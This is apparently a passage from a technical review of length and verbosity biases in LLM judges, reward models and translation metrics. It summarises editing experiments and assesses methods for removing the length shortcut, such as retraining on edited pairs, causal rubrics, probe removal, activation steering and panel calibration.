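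Reward models return continuous scores, which removes the rounding, but a real interaction in the scores could still have more than one cause. *PRISM* (2026) asked judges to give more or less weight to each of two properties of a response, in all four combinations, and found interactions about a third as large as the main effects. The measurements cannot show whether the two requests changed each other's influence on the judge's weights or whether the score was a curved function of those weights. The 0.05 in the basil example has the same ambiguity. Padding might help the evaluator credit each point, or the evaluator's scores might rise faster as answers get better. Testing more than two lengths and two levels of content would help separate these explanations, but it would require writing and checking more texts.

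## What editing experiments have found in current evaluators

Several recent experiments apply such edits to LLM judges and translation metrics. When an answer gains extra words but no extra content, some evaluators rate it higher, some rate it the same, and some rate it lower. The effect depends largely on what kind of words are added.

### Filler, elaboration and repetition

*Judging the Judges* tested five judges with two kinds of edit. In 50 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded a short answer from an average of 64 words to 178 by adding elaboration but no new facts. In another 25 pairs, the experimenter shortened a complete answer from an average of 485 words to 182 by cutting it off at the end of a sentence.

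The expansions, which add padding first, isolate the direct effect of length. The cuts remove words and content together, so they measure the total effect of shortening an answer. In the table, the filler score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A judge with no preference scores 0.

| Judge | Filler score, minimal prompt | Filler score, step-by-step prompt | Filler score, step-by-step prompt with rubric | Preferred the complete answer to the cut one, minimal prompt |
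|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the minimal prompt, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored filler. The evidence that any judge penalized it is weak. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, and GPT-4o's −0.04 is a net difference of two. Claude's result could easily be chance unless nearly all its other verdicts were ties.

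A judge that only counted words would also prefer the complete answers, so the last column doesn't show on its own that a judge responds to content. It is more informative for GPT-4o and Claude, which didn't favor filler under the same prompt and so were probably responding to the missing content.

In 16 of the 50 pairs, the edit meant to expand the answer made it shorter. The analysis counts preferences for whichever text is longer, so in those pairs it treats a preference for the unedited answer as a preference for length, though that answer may also have contained more information.

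Changing the prompt can also make a judge agree more with people overall while becoming more favorable to filler. The step-by-step prompt with a rubric, run in both answer orders, raised Claude's agreement with human votes from 58.0% to 69.5% on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human ratings. It also moved Claude's filler score from −0.12 to +0.14.

These tests ran between April and June 2025, so the judges are now about a year and a half old. The Claude Sonnet 4 version was dated May 14, 2025. The exact versions of GPT-4o and the Gemini models are uncertain because the experimenter used general names that providers can redirect to newer versions.

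In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen judges, including some newer ones. They built answers to factual questions from a fixed number of statements, some true and some false. About half the answers were terse, and the rest had added clauses that sounded authoritative but conveyed no information. Of the experiments in this group, this one is closest to the four-text design because it varied correctness and elaboration independently.

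Their model of the judge's choice between answers 1 and 2 is

log-odds = (θ₁ − θ₂) + c(x₁ − x₂) + κ,

where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 if the answer is elaborated and 0 if it is terse, c is the weight on elaboration, and κ is the preference for the answer shown first. If each answer appears in only one form, comparisons can't determine c. Adding any amount to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtracting the same amount from c leaves every prediction unchanged. Showing the same content in both forms removes this ambiguity. In the main benchmark, Xu and colleagues could instead assume that quality and elaboration were unrelated, because they had constructed the answers that way.

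The estimated weight was 1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.45 for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B and 1.32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In a separate test on pairs of equal quality, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer every time. Xu and colleagues found no such bias in fifteen frontier judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Obvious filler made judges less likely to prefer an answer. Xu and colleagues conclude that judges respond to apparent substance rather than raw length.

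A small test in *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) fits this explanation. KC padded answers by repeating some of their sentences. A compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of English judgments, 17.5% of Arabic and Swahili ones, and 25% of Hindi ones. Each figure comes from only 10 original answers and 40 judgments, so the model preferred the padded answer 3 times in English and 10 times in Hindi. In Swahili, reversing the order of the answers changed the verdict about half the time, so some of the apparent preference there may be noise.

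### When longer text scores lower

A translation metric's score should not change when a source text and its translation grow longer together and the translation stays free of errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this with professional translations from English into ten languages. They started with the first segment of each document (one or two sentences) and added the next four segments one at a time. Their 100-point scale deducts 4 points for a minor error and 20 for a major one.

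Their comparison of equally good translations, described earlier, instead kept the source fixed and varied the wording, using 1,759 pairs of paraphrases. The first experiment therefore varied the amount of correct content, and the second varied verbosity.

| Metric | Points lost from one segment to five | Preferred the longer paraphrase, from English | Preferred the longer paraphrase, into English |
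|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 (learned) | 4.0–8.0 | 43.6% | 48.1% |
| CometKiwi (learned) | 1.5–5.6 | 49.6% | 39.6% |
| xCOMET-XL (learned) | – | 47.6% | 46.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B judge | 2.5–9.3 | 49.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-8B judge | 5.4–13.5 | 50.1% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 judge, fine-tuned | 1.7–5.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro judge | 1.8–8.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash judge | – | 59.4% | 57.8% |

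All six metrics in the first experiment gave lower scores to the longer passages, in every language pair. In the second experiment, the learned metrics tended to score the shorter paraphrase higher, the two small LLM judges were close to neutral, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score the longer one higher. An evaluator can therefore penalize a long passage without giving higher scores to concise wording.

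Some of the lost points may reflect real translation errors. Zhang and colleagues treated the translations as error-free because professionals had edited them, but a professional translation could contain one minor error in four added segments, which would account for a loss of 4 points. The largest loss, 13.5 points, would require more than three minor errors.

MetricX-24's length penalty may come from its training data, where long translations without errors were rare, so the model could learn to associate length with mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version to predict errors per unit of length, the penalty shrank for passages of more than three segments.

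The penalty also depended on content. When the first segment contained a major error, MetricX-24's score changed less as correct segments followed. A minor error made little difference. The fine-tuned Gemini judge showed no consistent interaction of this kind between length and content.

The near-neutral results for paraphrases need cautious interpretation because most pairs differed little in length. The texts were roughly 200 to 500 tokens long, and about 60% of the pairs differed by no more than 20 tokens. In some languages, CometKiwi's preference grew with the length difference. For translations from Japanese into English, it preferred the shorter text in 61% of pairs that differed by up to 20 tokens and in all 10 pairs that differed by more than 60.

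### Length can predict a score difference without causing it

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied what happens when a developer replaces a judge with a newer version. They had Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 score the same 220 machine learning research proposals and calculated the difference between the two scores for each proposal.

They then predicted this gap from the proposal's length, year, subfield, reviewers' scores and a few other features. The features explained 46% of the variation, and length was one of the strongest predictors (t = −3.7). Gemma 4's scores tended to be higher relative to Gemma 3's when proposals were longer. One possible explanation is that Gemma 4 gives more credit for length.

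An editing experiment did not support this. Zhang and Yang took the 24 proposals with the most unusual gaps and had a language model compress them to a median of 69% of their original length while keeping every technical claim and number, as instructed. Both judges scored each version three times. Compression changed the size of the gap by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to +0.21). Removing hedges and rhetorical emphasis while keeping the length about the same changed it by 0.04.

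Random variation in the original gaps doesn't explain this result. When the judges scored the unedited proposals again, the new gaps had a correlation of 0.93 with the old ones.

Length can predict the gap without being a mediator if a confounder affects both. For example, a more rigorous proposal may need more words, and Gemma 4 may reward rigor more than Gemma 3 does. Shortening a proposal without making it less rigorous would then leave the gap unchanged. The regression included reviewers' ratings of rigor, but if those ratings are imperfect, the length coefficient would still include some of rigor's effect.

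This experiment doesn't show that either Gemma model is free of a length shortcut. If length inflated both models' scores by the same amount, compression would lower both scores equally and leave the gap unchanged. Zhang and Yang also measured the size of the gap regardless of which judge had scored higher. A shift in one direction would widen some gaps and narrow others, so the changes could partly cancel. The confidence interval rules out average changes of more than about 0.2 standard deviations, but not smaller ones.

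### Changing what a text claims while keeping its length

Padding may leave a judge's scores unchanged because the judge detects it, or because the scores barely respond to anything. Zhang and Yang found an extreme case in Mistral Small 3.2, which gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Neither padding nor better content could have changed those scores much. Testing the valid route therefore requires edits that change the content but keep the length the same.

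*A Judge Should Know What Changed* describes edits to single scientific claims that kept length nearly constant, with a median change of about 5%. Some edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". Three annotators compared the sentences without knowing which one had been edited, and a majority confirmed the intended change in 246 of 288 cases.

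The researchers also made harmless edits to formatting, tone and word order. They collected graded scores from seven judges and set each judge's cutoff so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left its verdict unchanged. On average, the judges' verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim.

Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the largest share of edits (56.1%) and Llama 4 Scout to the smallest (9.3%). The judges responded to 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim, 26.2% of those that made a claim more certain, and 21.0% of those that deleted a hedge, so an overconfident answer will often keep its score.

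The valid route can therefore be strong for large losses of content and weak for small but important changes. The judges in *Judging the Judges* nearly always detected when more than half of an answer was missing, while the judges here usually missed a changed word or phrase. However, the two studies used different judges and tasks. The 31.9% is a lower bound on sensitivity, since a judge may have lowered its grade without crossing the cutoff.

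This experiment did not estimate the length shortcut. The researchers had planned two kinds of harmless edit that lengthened the claim, but dropped both because the annotators disagreed about whether they were harmless. The first batch of 46 padding edits included phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new, and annotators thought that 67.4% of the edits changed the claim. After a filter removed such phrases, the figure fell to 10.9%, but one annotator still thought that a more precise description changed the claim.

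The elaborations used by Xu and colleagues may have a similar problem. A clause written to sound authoritative may seem to support a statement even if it contains no new fact. Some of the measured preference could then be a response to perceived content, though rewarding such clauses would still be an error.

### How large the shortcut is

The results are easier to compare as win rates for the longer version. If ties count as half a win, a filler score of +0.44 means a win rate of 72%. A log-odds weight of 1.78 means a win rate of 86% when the two answers are equal in quality. The filler results below are for the minimal prompt.

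| Evaluator | What made the text longer | Win rate of the longer version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Authoritative elaboration | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Authoritative elaboration | 86% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | Authoritative elaboration | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Authoritative elaboration | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Filler | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filler | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Filler | 62% |
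| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wordier translation | 58–59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wordier translation | About 49% |
| GPT-4o | Filler | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Filler | 44% |
| CometKiwi | Wordier translation into English | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Repeated sentences, in English | 7.5%, with ties counted as losses |

The shortcut of favoring longer responses is clearest in small or inexpensive judges when the added text is confident elaboration, and in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro when it is filler. CometKiwi has the opposite shortcut and favors shorter text.

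For Llama 3.3 70B, the shortcut can be compared with the total effect of length, because adding filler and cutting answers changed length by similar ratios (2.8 and 2.7). The shortcut's 72% win rate is 0.94 in log-odds. The preference for complete answers over cut ones is between 1.99 and 2.75, depending on how many of the remaining verdicts were ties. The shortcut would then be between a third and a half of the total effect, and the rest would come from content. This is only a rough estimate, since the two edits used different answers. The same calculation can't be done for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it chose the complete answer all 25 times and a 100% win rate has no finite log-odds.

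In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, each set of 30 answers contained five that were entirely correct. When the researchers ranked answers by Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts alone, only half of the correct ones reached the top five on average. Adjusting for elaboration raised this to 82%. For this judge, elaboration was often enough to put an answer with errors above a terse, entirely correct one.

Other features, such as formatting, can bias the same judges more than length does. *Judging the Judges* also compared the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. For four of the five judges, the preference for Markdown was larger than any length preference, when measured the same way as the filler score. Claude Sonnet 4 scored +0.68 for Markdown, despite showing no preference for filler. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred Markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o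 preferred it at least 73% of the time.

Averaging the win rates in the table would be a mistake, even for a single judge. Llama-3.1-8B strongly favored elaborated answers but was neutral between translations of different lengths. Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar preferences in two experiments, even though the longer text was nearly three times as long in one and usually less than 10% longer in the other. The tasks, prompts and kinds of added text all differed, so the results don't show a consistent effect per word.

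The method of measurement can greatly change how biased a judge appears. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer every time in Xu and colleagues' test, but *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias of only 0.010 for it on MT-Bench, the highest value among 21 judges. That measure was based on differences in length between responses, so a small value does not rule out a strong preference for a particular kind of padding. The paper also warns against generalizing beyond the one set of judge instructions it used.

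None of the editing experiments covers judges as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which Ansari and colleagues studied without editing the answers. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that stronger judges are less easily misled by elaboration, but *Judging the Judges* found that changing the prompt was enough to make GPT-4o favor filler.

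## Removing the shortcut from a reward model or a panel of judges

A developer who finds that a learned evaluator rewards length for its own sake can retrain the evaluator, edit its internal state while it processes a response, or change how a panel of judges combines its scores. The methods below are all meant to remove the direct path from length to score (L → S) or a similar shortcut, but they differ in what they require and in what they assume about length and content.

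| Method | What it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Edited preference pairs | Answers edited to change only length or only content | Training data |
| Causal rubrics | A list of the qualities that matter, and answers edited along each one | Training data |
| Factored representations | Ordinary preference pairs | The reward model's structure |
| Probe removal | Concise and verbose versions of correct answers | The reward model's internal state |
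| Steering | Original and edited answers with different scores | The judge's internal state |
| Panel calibration | Edited texts scored by every judge, and some labeled examples | How the panel combines its scores |

### Retraining on edited pairs

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, started with 50,000 pairs of responses from a public preference dataset. In each pair, the preferred response was clearly the longer one. GPT-4o-mini then produced two kinds of edit:

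- content-fixed edits, which lengthen or shorten an answer by adding or cutting filler, repetition and roundabout phrasing;
- length-fixed edits, which change what an answer conveys, for example by removing details, while keeping it about as long.

A classifier checked whether each content-fixed edit had kept the meaning, and more than 99% passed this filter. Kaliutau found that rewrites often change more than intended, so the high pass rate may reflect a lenient filter more than accurate editing.

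To diagnose bias, Kim and colleagues scored each pair with a reference model, OpenLLaMA-3B, instead of using the human labels. When the model preferred a long answer, A, to a short one, B, they compared B with several versions of A shortened to B's length, and A with several versions of B lengthened to A's. They classified a pair as length-biased if the ranking reversed in more than half of these comparisons, as it did for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.4%).

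If the shortened A loses to B, the two texts become a retraining pair with B as the preferred answer. Kim and colleagues also add pairs in which an original answer beats an edit of the same length with worse content. The final set has 412,286 pairs.

### What a flip after shortening shows

If the edit preserves all the content, and length and content don't interact, a flip shows that length decided the original ranking, because the two answers are now equally long and the evaluator gives B more credit for content. The inference can fail when length and content interact. In the running example with an interaction, the long, full answer scores 0.55, and a short version that conveys everything in it scores 0.30.

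| Score of the short rival | Score of the long answer after shortening | Reason for the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | The rival has more content, and the long answer had won on length |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | The editor dropped a third of the long answer's extra content |
| 0.32 | 0.30 | The long answer's extra content was worth 0.35 at its original length |

Only the comparison with the rival that scores 0.40 shows a clear shortcut. A faithful edit would have scored 0.30 and still have won against the rival at 0.25. The comparison with the rival at 0.32 shows a shortcut only if the interaction between length and content is undeserved.

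The absence of a flip doesn't show that the evaluator is unbiased either. Against a rival that scores 0.10, the shortened answer still wins, although 0.25 of the original lead came from length. The rule finds pairs in which length may have changed the winner but doesn't measure the size of the shortcut.

The 47.4% figure also needs a baseline. Reber and colleagues found that rewriting an answer can change its score even when the length stays the same. If the edits scrambled the rankings at random, about half of the comparisons would flip, and the rule would flag somewhat under half of the pairs, which is not far from the observed rate. Applying the same rule to neutral rewrites would show how much of that rate is due to length.

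### What equal-length pairs can teach

The retraining pairs contain answers of about the same length, so a model can't use length to predict which one wins. A model trained only on such pairs has no reason to learn the shortcut. Removing one that a model already has is harder. In the version of the running example without an interaction, the difference between two scores is

S₁ − S₂ = 0.6(C₁ − C₂) + 0.2(L₁ − L₂).

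When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero whatever the weight on length. Changing a linear model's length weight from 0.2 therefore doesn't reduce the training loss on these pairs. A neural network's length preference may still disappear as its other parameters change, but the loss on these pairs doesn't directly penalize it.

The results are consistent with this. Kim and colleagues tested their models on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. A reward model with ordinary training agreed with people on 24.9% of these pairs. Updating it with LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of added parameters, left agreement at 24.8%. Updating all of its parameters raised agreement to 49.3%, and training from the OpenLLaMA-3B base model gave 50.8%.

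These improved figures are close to the 50% that random guessing would give. So are the results on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The fully updated model's accuracy was between 49.1% and 52.9% in all four categories, and its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1% after the update. Kim and colleagues describe the new results as more balanced across categories, but a model that had lost its preference for length and could barely detect content would also be expected to produce them. Chatbots trained against the corrected models nevertheless did better than one trained against the original.

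The training data may also contain a new shortcut. Length-fixed pairs make up just over half of the data, and in every one, the losing answer is the one that GPT-4o-mini edited. A reward model could learn to penalize GPT-4o-mini's style instead of the missing content. Adding pairs in which an edit improves the content would make this less likely.

### Causal rubrics

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which uses a language model to list the qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as factuality and relevance. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Nobody has to list the spurious features, because Crome assumes that the true reward depends only on the listed qualities and treats every other feature as spurious.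 If the list omits concision, for example, Crome treats it as spurious even though it saves the reader time.

Crome also trains on ties. It takes two answers and pairs them with an unrelated question, so that two answers about storing basil might appear under a question about tax law. Neither answer is relevant, so they should get the same score. The penalty for a tied pair is

−½ [log P(1 beats 2) + log P(2 beats 1)].

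The loss on a tied pair is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by two points. If one of two irrelevant answers is 100 tokens longer and scores 0.20 higher for that reason, training will push the weight on length toward zero. Tied pairs therefore provide direct evidence against a length shortcut, which equal-length pairs do not.

However, length may have a different effect in irrelevant answers. In the running example with an interaction, 100 extra tokens add 0.20 when content is at the baseline. If an irrelevant answer has one unit less content than the baseline, the same tokens add only 0.10. A correction that subtracts 0.10 per 100 extra tokens everywhere would remove only half of the shortcut at the baseline.

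Crome's theoretical analysis assumes that spurious attributes are not descendants of causal ones, so changing a causal attribute such as factuality does not change any spurious attribute. Under this and other idealized conditions, including perfect edits, the error in estimating the true reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. A reward model could then learn the right weights even if an answer had thousands of irrelevant attributes.

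Graph A satisfies this assumption because length affects content but content does not affect length. Graph B violates it because adding content makes an answer longer. Suppose the improved answer in every pair has one more unit of content and is therefore 100 tokens longer. The data then determine only the sum of the weights on content and length. A sum of 0.8 could mean 0.6 for content and 0.2 for length, or 0 for content and 0.8 for length.

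Srivastava and colleagues recognize that changing an answer's quality can also change a spurious feature, such as when length changes with clarity, and they rely on the tied pairs to deal with this. Their experiments support this choice, since every version of Crome trained with some kind of tied pair was more robust than the version trained only on improved and worsened answers.

On RewardBench, a pairwise preference model based on Gemma-2-9B scored 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM, an earlier data augmentation method, and 87.8% with Crome. A Bradley-Terry reward model with the same base scored 79.1%, 83.5% and 85.5% with the same three methods. Most of the gain over RRM was in safety and reasoning. On difficult chat questions, the Bradley-Terry version of Crome scored lower than RRM (65.8% against 69.2%).

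A second benchmark, reWordBench, applies 23 transformations that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing an answer or adding irrelevant text. The pairwise version of Crome beat RRM on 21 of them. This is good evidence of robustness to surface changes in general, but neither benchmark isolates the effect of length. A test with padded and compressed answers would show how much of the length shortcut remains.

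### Splitting the reward model's representation

Crome separates causal and spurious attributes through its training data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* tries to separate them inside the model, using ordinary preference pairs. A language model turns the instruction and response into an internal representation, which is a list of numbers. An encoder splits this list into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and only the causal part is used to compute the reward.

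Several training objectives determine how the representation is split. The causal part must predict human preferences while keeping as little other information as possible. A decoder must be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together. An adversary is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail.

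The paper's invariance condition requires the reward to be statistically independent of the non-causal part, which should contain, for example, response length. Taken literally, this condition would remove too much. Suppose content C is 0.5L plus variation unrelated to length L. A reward of 0.6C has no length shortcut, but it still correlates with length because longer answers tend to have more content. In this linear example, making the reward independent of length requires subtracting the content that length predicts, which leaves 0.6(C − 0.5L).

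| Difference from the baseline answer | Reward for content alone | Reward independent of length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more tokens and 0.5 more units of content | 0.30 | 0 |
| 100 more tokens of padding | 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 more units of content at the same length | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The independent reward gives no credit for the content that normally comes with a longer answer, so it blocks the valid effect of length as well as the shortcut. Instead, length should make no difference to the score once content is fixed, or S(l, c) = S(l′, c). Meeting this condition requires the causal part to represent content separately from length.

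The training objectives don't guarantee that length stays out of the causal part. In ordinary preference data, length helps predict which answer people chose, so the adversary could use any length information in the non-causal part. The encoder can prevent this by removing length from that part, but the decoder still needs length to reconstruct the representation. Training can therefore push the encoder to put length in the causal part, where it can affect the reward. This can happen because the adversary is trained to find features that predict preferences, whether or not those features should affect preferences.

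In practice, the method did better than this argument suggests. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. On test answers where the phrase was equally common on both sides, an ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than without the manipulation, while the factored model's was 1.7 points lower. The phrase adds no useful content, so this is a clean test of a shortcut, but the phrase is also easier to separate from content than length is.

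The test for length is weaker. The researchers grouped the preferred answers to mathematics problems by length and compared the average rewards. The factored model's averages were nearly constant, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the other models tended to give longer answers lower rewards. But these averages combine answers to different problems, and adding a constant to every reward for one problem would change the averages without changing the model's preference between any two answers to that problem. Nearly constant averages therefore don't show that length has no effect on those preferences.

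The factored model also predicted preferences more accurately. On mathematics problems from datasets outside its training data, its accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 83.0% for the next best model. On dialogue, it was 62.3%, compared with 60.7%. These gains show that the split did not destroy useful information overall, but they do not show that it separated content from length correctly.

### Removing a direction from a reward model

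An evaluator's internal activations lie between the text and the score, so they are mediators too. Researchers can change them without rewriting the text. *One Bias After Another* does this with a probe, a direction in activation space that tracks some feature of the text.

To build a probe for length, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write answers to school mathematics problems. For each problem they kept a correct answer and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words, and had the model expand the correct one to an average of 477 words. The probe, p, points from the average activation for the concise correct answers to the average for the verbose correct answers. The correction then removes the part of each activation, h, that lies along p:

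corrected h = h − α(p · h)p.

Here p has length 1, p · h measures how far the activation extends along the probe, and α is the strength of the correction. With α = 1, every response has a value of zero along this direction. The reward is a linear function of h, so if a verbose answer's activation is 2 units further along p and each unit adds 0.1 to the reward, this correction removes 0.2 of the verbose answer's advantage.

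This removes whatever part of the effect of length passes through that direction. The researchers want to keep verbosity from leading the model to prefer a wrong answer when correctness is held fixed, but the reward may still be related to length. An ideal reward model would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or verbose.

All five reward models failed this test before the correction. An older one, based on DeBERTa, gave verbose answers higher scores. Several newer ones gave them lower scores and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one, perhaps because their developers had gone too far in trying to remove a preference for length. The correction reduced the bias in both directions.

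Results on RewardBench2, a harder successor to RewardBench, show how this goal differs from length neutrality. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model, but rose from 0.27 to 0.31 for one of the newer models. A developer who wanted no correlation would consider the increase a failure, but removing a penalty on verbosity should raise the correlation.

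Average accuracy on RewardBench2 was 70.1% before the length correction and 69.3% after it. The researchers describe this as no significant loss, using a margin of 5 percentage points. That margin is generous, because the top five models on the leaderboard differ by about that much. When each model chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% before the correction to 62.8% after it.

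A probe can also remove information that the evaluator should use. The researchers built probes for stated confidence and measured the correlation between each model's preference for high confidence on a question and whether it answered that question correctly. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, a half-strength correction left the correlation unchanged, but the full correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 because the model's response to confidence was already partly justified.

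The method worked poorly for agreement with the user. Reducing a model's tendency to agree with wrong suggestions also reduced its agreement with correct ones, or caused other problems. Removing length bias could be similarly difficult in open-ended writing if an evaluator represents length and useful detail along the same direction. The mathematics test can't rule this out, because it checks only the final answer and not the value of the explanation.

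### Steering a judge's internal state

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar directions in LLM judges. The study edited answers to 4,500 questions to add seven kinds of cue, including verbosity, invented citations and claims about other reviewers' opinions. Seven judges scored the results from 1 to 10. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding a few explanatory or transitional phrases raised the average score by about 0.16 points, while the unfavorable version of the verbosity edit lowered it by 0.60.

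The researchers then examined the activations of three open-weight judges. They found the direction in which an edit moved the activations, mainly using pairs where the score had changed by at least two points. Adding this direction to the activations for an unedited answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it for an edited answer brought the score close to the original. A random direction of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

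This shows that changing the activations along this direction is enough to change the score, but not that the edits affect the score through this direction. Even if the edits acted by another route, pushing the activations the opposite way along this direction could cancel their effect. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have found the judge's natural pathway.

A mediation test would give the judge the padded answer but set its activation along the direction to the value it had for the original answer. If S is the judge's score and H is that activation, the test compares S(padded, H(padded)) with S(padded, H(original)). The difference is the part of padding's effect that passes through the direction. The probe removal in *One Bias After Another* is closer to this test than adding a constant to the activation is, because it fixes the activation at one value for all responses.

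The main steering tests also used three kinds of edit that lower scores, so they don't show that steering can remove an undeserved reward for extra words. A more immediate use of the judge's activations may be to flag unreliable scores. On three benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find the directions, the activations predicted whether an edit would lower a judge's score with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking). Steering and flagging both require access to the judge's activations, which commercial providers don't usually offer.

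### Why agreement among judges is not enough

Developers often combine several judges to cancel out their errors, but this fails if the judges share a preference for length, because they then make the same mistakes. *VoirDire* proves that the judges' scores alone may not reveal this shared preference.

The theorem considers a panel whose scores for a response form a list of numbers, x, with one entry per judge:

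x = uq + vc.

Here q is the response's quality and c is a nuisance feature such as length (not the content C used elsewhere). Both are standard normal and independent of each other. The orthogonal unit vectors u and v give each judge's sensitivity to quality and to the nuisance, respectively. By the theorem, even unlimited data on x cannot identify u.

The proof rotates both pairs of quantities by the same angle, θ. Define

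- u′ = u cos θ + v sin θ and v′ = −u sin θ + v cos θ;
- q′ = q cos θ + c sin θ and c′ = −q sin θ + c cos θ.

Multiplying out shows that u′q′ + v′c′ = uq + vc, so the scores are the same. The rotated q′ and c′ are also independent, with the same normal distribution as q and c. The data therefore fit u′ as the direction of quality just as well as they fit u.

For example, suppose higher quality raises the scores of all four judges on a panel by half a point, while extra length raises the first two judges' scores by half a point and lowers the other two by the same amount. If quality and length swap roles, the scores have the same distribution, but the judges now agree about length instead of quality. An analyst who assumes that whatever the judges agree on is quality would be right in the first case but would mistake length for quality in the second.

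The result depends on the model's assumptions. With other distributions, an analyst might be able to separate the two directions from the scores alone, but would still need outside information to know which direction represented quality.

### Calibrating a panel with edited texts

Edits can provide that information. If padding leaves quality unchanged, the change in the panel's scores, Δ, comes only from the nuisance feature and random variation. The method in *VoirDire* makes several kinds of edit, such as tightening the wording or changing the format, and computes the matrix

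G = average of ΔΔᵀ.

Each entry of G measures how strongly two judges' scores move together in response to the edits. The method then adjusts every list of scores:

adjusted x = x − αGx / λ,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of G and α is between 0 and 1. This shrinks the scores most along the direction that the edits affect most. In the four-judge example, it gives uq + (1 − α)vc, so α = 1 removes the nuisance and leaves quality intact.

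The method then chooses a weight for each judge. The weights, w, maximize

variance of (w · adjusted x) / (wᵀGw + ρ‖w‖²).

The numerator favors weights that distinguish between responses, and the denominator penalizes weights that make the combined score sensitive to the edits. The constant ρ limits the effect of this penalty.

The correction works cleanly in the example only because quality and length change the four judges' scores in different proportions. If better content and extra padding each raised all four scores equally, they would share a direction in the space of scores. Setting α = 1 would then remove the effect of quality along with that of length, leaving only the judges' disagreements. A panel of similar judges is therefore hard to correct this way, even with perfect edits.

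The method beat the best existing aggregation method on 11 of 12 datasets. The tests used panels of 11 or 20 small open-weight judges and 32 edited pairs for each kind of edit. The table shows the largest improvements and the one loss.

| Dataset | Measure | Best existing method | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Average error in stars (lower is better) | 0.694 | 0.508 |
| RewardBench 2 | Accuracy | 60.5% | 65.8% |
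| Chatbot Arena | Accuracy | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Accuracy | 74.7% | 73.9% |

The method reduced error by an average of 7.4% on the six datasets with numerical scores and raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points on the six with labels or preferences. On three datasets, including CivilComments, the best setting was α = 0, where the method leaves the judges' scores unchanged and uses the edits only to choose the weights.

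Human labels also contribute to these results. The researchers chose α, ρ and the kinds of edit, from between 12 and 53 options, by measuring accuracy on labeled examples that made up 10 to 15% of each dataset. The comparison doesn't include a method that fits the judges' weights directly to the same labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the edits. The labels also determine what counts as a nuisance. If voters reward padding, a correction that removes the judges' preference for padding may reduce accuracy, and the selection procedure would then tend to reject it.

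A separate test measured the shortcut more directly. It used the same GPT-4 edits, which add rich formatting or references, and recorded how much they changed the panel's combined score. With the best existing method, the average change was 0.42 points for formatting and 0.29 for references, on a scale from 1 to 10. VoirDire reduced these changes to 0.30 and 0.23, or by about 29% and 21%.

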